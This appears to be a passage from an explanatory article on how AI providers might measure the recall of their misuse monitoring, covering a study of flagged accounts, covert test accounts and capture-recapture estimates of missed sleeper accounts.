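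Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of their study. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. Anthropic has since used the findings to update its classifiers. This should help catch similar accounts, but it could also make the next set of cases look more like this one, regardless of what other misusers are doing.

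A provider could measure recall more fairly by running its own test accounts. Staff would use them normally for several months, then send harmless requests that imitate misuse, without telling the reviewers. Because the provider would know how many test accounts existed, it could calculate the share its checks found. The result would apply only to the kinds of behaviour staff had thought to imitate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft do not appear to have published such a test.

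Tips from outsiders could help a provider estimate how many sleeper accounts it misses. Suppose its monitoring finds 40 sleeper accounts, and outside tips lead to ten, two of which monitoring had already found. Monitoring caught 20% of the accounts in the tips. If it catches the same share of all sleeper accounts, the total is about 200. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations, but it assumes that the two sources find accounts independently. If both tend to find the accounts that cause the most visible harm, the true total is higher.
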